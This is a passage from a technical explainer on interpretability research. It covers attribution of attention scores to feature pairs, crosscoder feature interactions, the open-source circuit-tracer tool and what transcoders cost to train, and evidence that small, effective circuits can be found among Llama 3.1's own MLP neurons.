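$$\text{score}(q, k) = \sum_i \sum_j f_i(q)\, f_j(k)\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{terms with constants and errors}$$

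where the head's matrix $W_{QK}$ determines which features match. Each term assigns part of the score to a pair of features. If 100 features are active at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, and the researchers inspect the largest.

Researchers also need to know which heads carry each edge. In a model with ten heads per layer, information can pass through any head or stay in the residual stream at each layer, so there are $11^3 = 1{,}331$ routes through three layers, not counting the choice of positions. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using SAE features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But the edges then pass through the original MLP blocks, so they are no longer linear.

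On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature so that these heads could no longer match it at "Sally", the model predicted common aunts' names instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to tokens with features that mark a correct answer. Experiments that weakened these features at B and added them to A or C supported this explanation.

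The method explains attention scores before the softmax, but whether a head attends to a word also depends on the scores of competing words. Users have to look for those influences by hand. In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues also left out the effect of word order. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting the joint space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts. A head gives a high score when the query and key align within one of these parts.

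MLP blocks raise a related problem, because several features can act on the same neuron. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studied a 33-million-parameter model with a crosscoder, which is an SAE that covers several layers at once. In the model's second layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 10% of the performance that the full set of features had recovered. Training with a penalty on such overlaps raised this to 63%. With ordinary training, a single feature is therefore not enough to explain a neuron's behaviour, and the effects of separate features may not sum to their combined effect.

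### Open tools and their cost

Researchers without access to Claude's weights can use *circuit-tracer*, an open-source package that computes attribution graphs, displays them in a browser and lets users change features to test them. Anthropic credits it to its research fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, and has used it to study multi-step reasoning in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, presents replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

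The package only works with models that already have trained transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. For the 9-billion-parameter version, they estimate that a transcoder with 5 million features would take 3,844 hours. Every new model needs its own transcoder, so it would be useful to know whether the model's original neurons are good enough for attribution.

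### Whether neurons are enough

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. Those studies scored the entries of an MLP block's output instead of the entries of the long vector inside the block, even though the non-linear function acts on individual entries only in the long vector.

The verb agreement tests were repeated on Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 sentence pairs to find each circuit and 40 to test it. Under Integrated Gradients, circuits made from the long vector's entries were about 100 times smaller than those made from the output's entries, but still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Switching to relevance patching removed this remaining difference. About 200 neurons then reproduced nearly all of the behaviour, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. Neurons have no reconstruction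 error, so these circuits need no error nodes.

Arora, Wu and colleagues then traced the Dallas question in the chat version of the same model. They found 257 neurons with high scores and selected 23 whose descriptions, written by another language model, were especially meaningful. These fell into six groups similar to those in Haiku, including Dallas, Texas and "say a capital". Changing any group except "state" altered the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas group produced capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

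These results show that researchers can find small, effective circuits without learned features, at least for verb agreement and questions like this one, but not that neurons are as easy to understand as learned features. The 23 neurons were chosen for their clear descriptions, and nobody has explained the other 234 in the same detail. The connections are even harder to understand, since reaching 80% faithfulness on verb agreement took about 100,000 edges between neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

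The evidence that features are easier to interpret also has gaps. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features did substantially better than neurons on automated measures of interpretability, but they had set the neurons' low activations to zero. They didn't trace circuits through ordinary neurons with the same gradient method. The crowdworkers' ratings are for Pythia-70M, and Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any entry of an activation vector, including entries that hadn't passed through a non-linear function.

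The answer may also depend on the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues suggest that gated MLP blocks, in which one set of values controls how much of another passes through, may let a model store more concepts without making its neurons less selective. Llama 3.1 has gated blocks and Pythia does not, which might explain some of the difference between the two studies of verb agreement.
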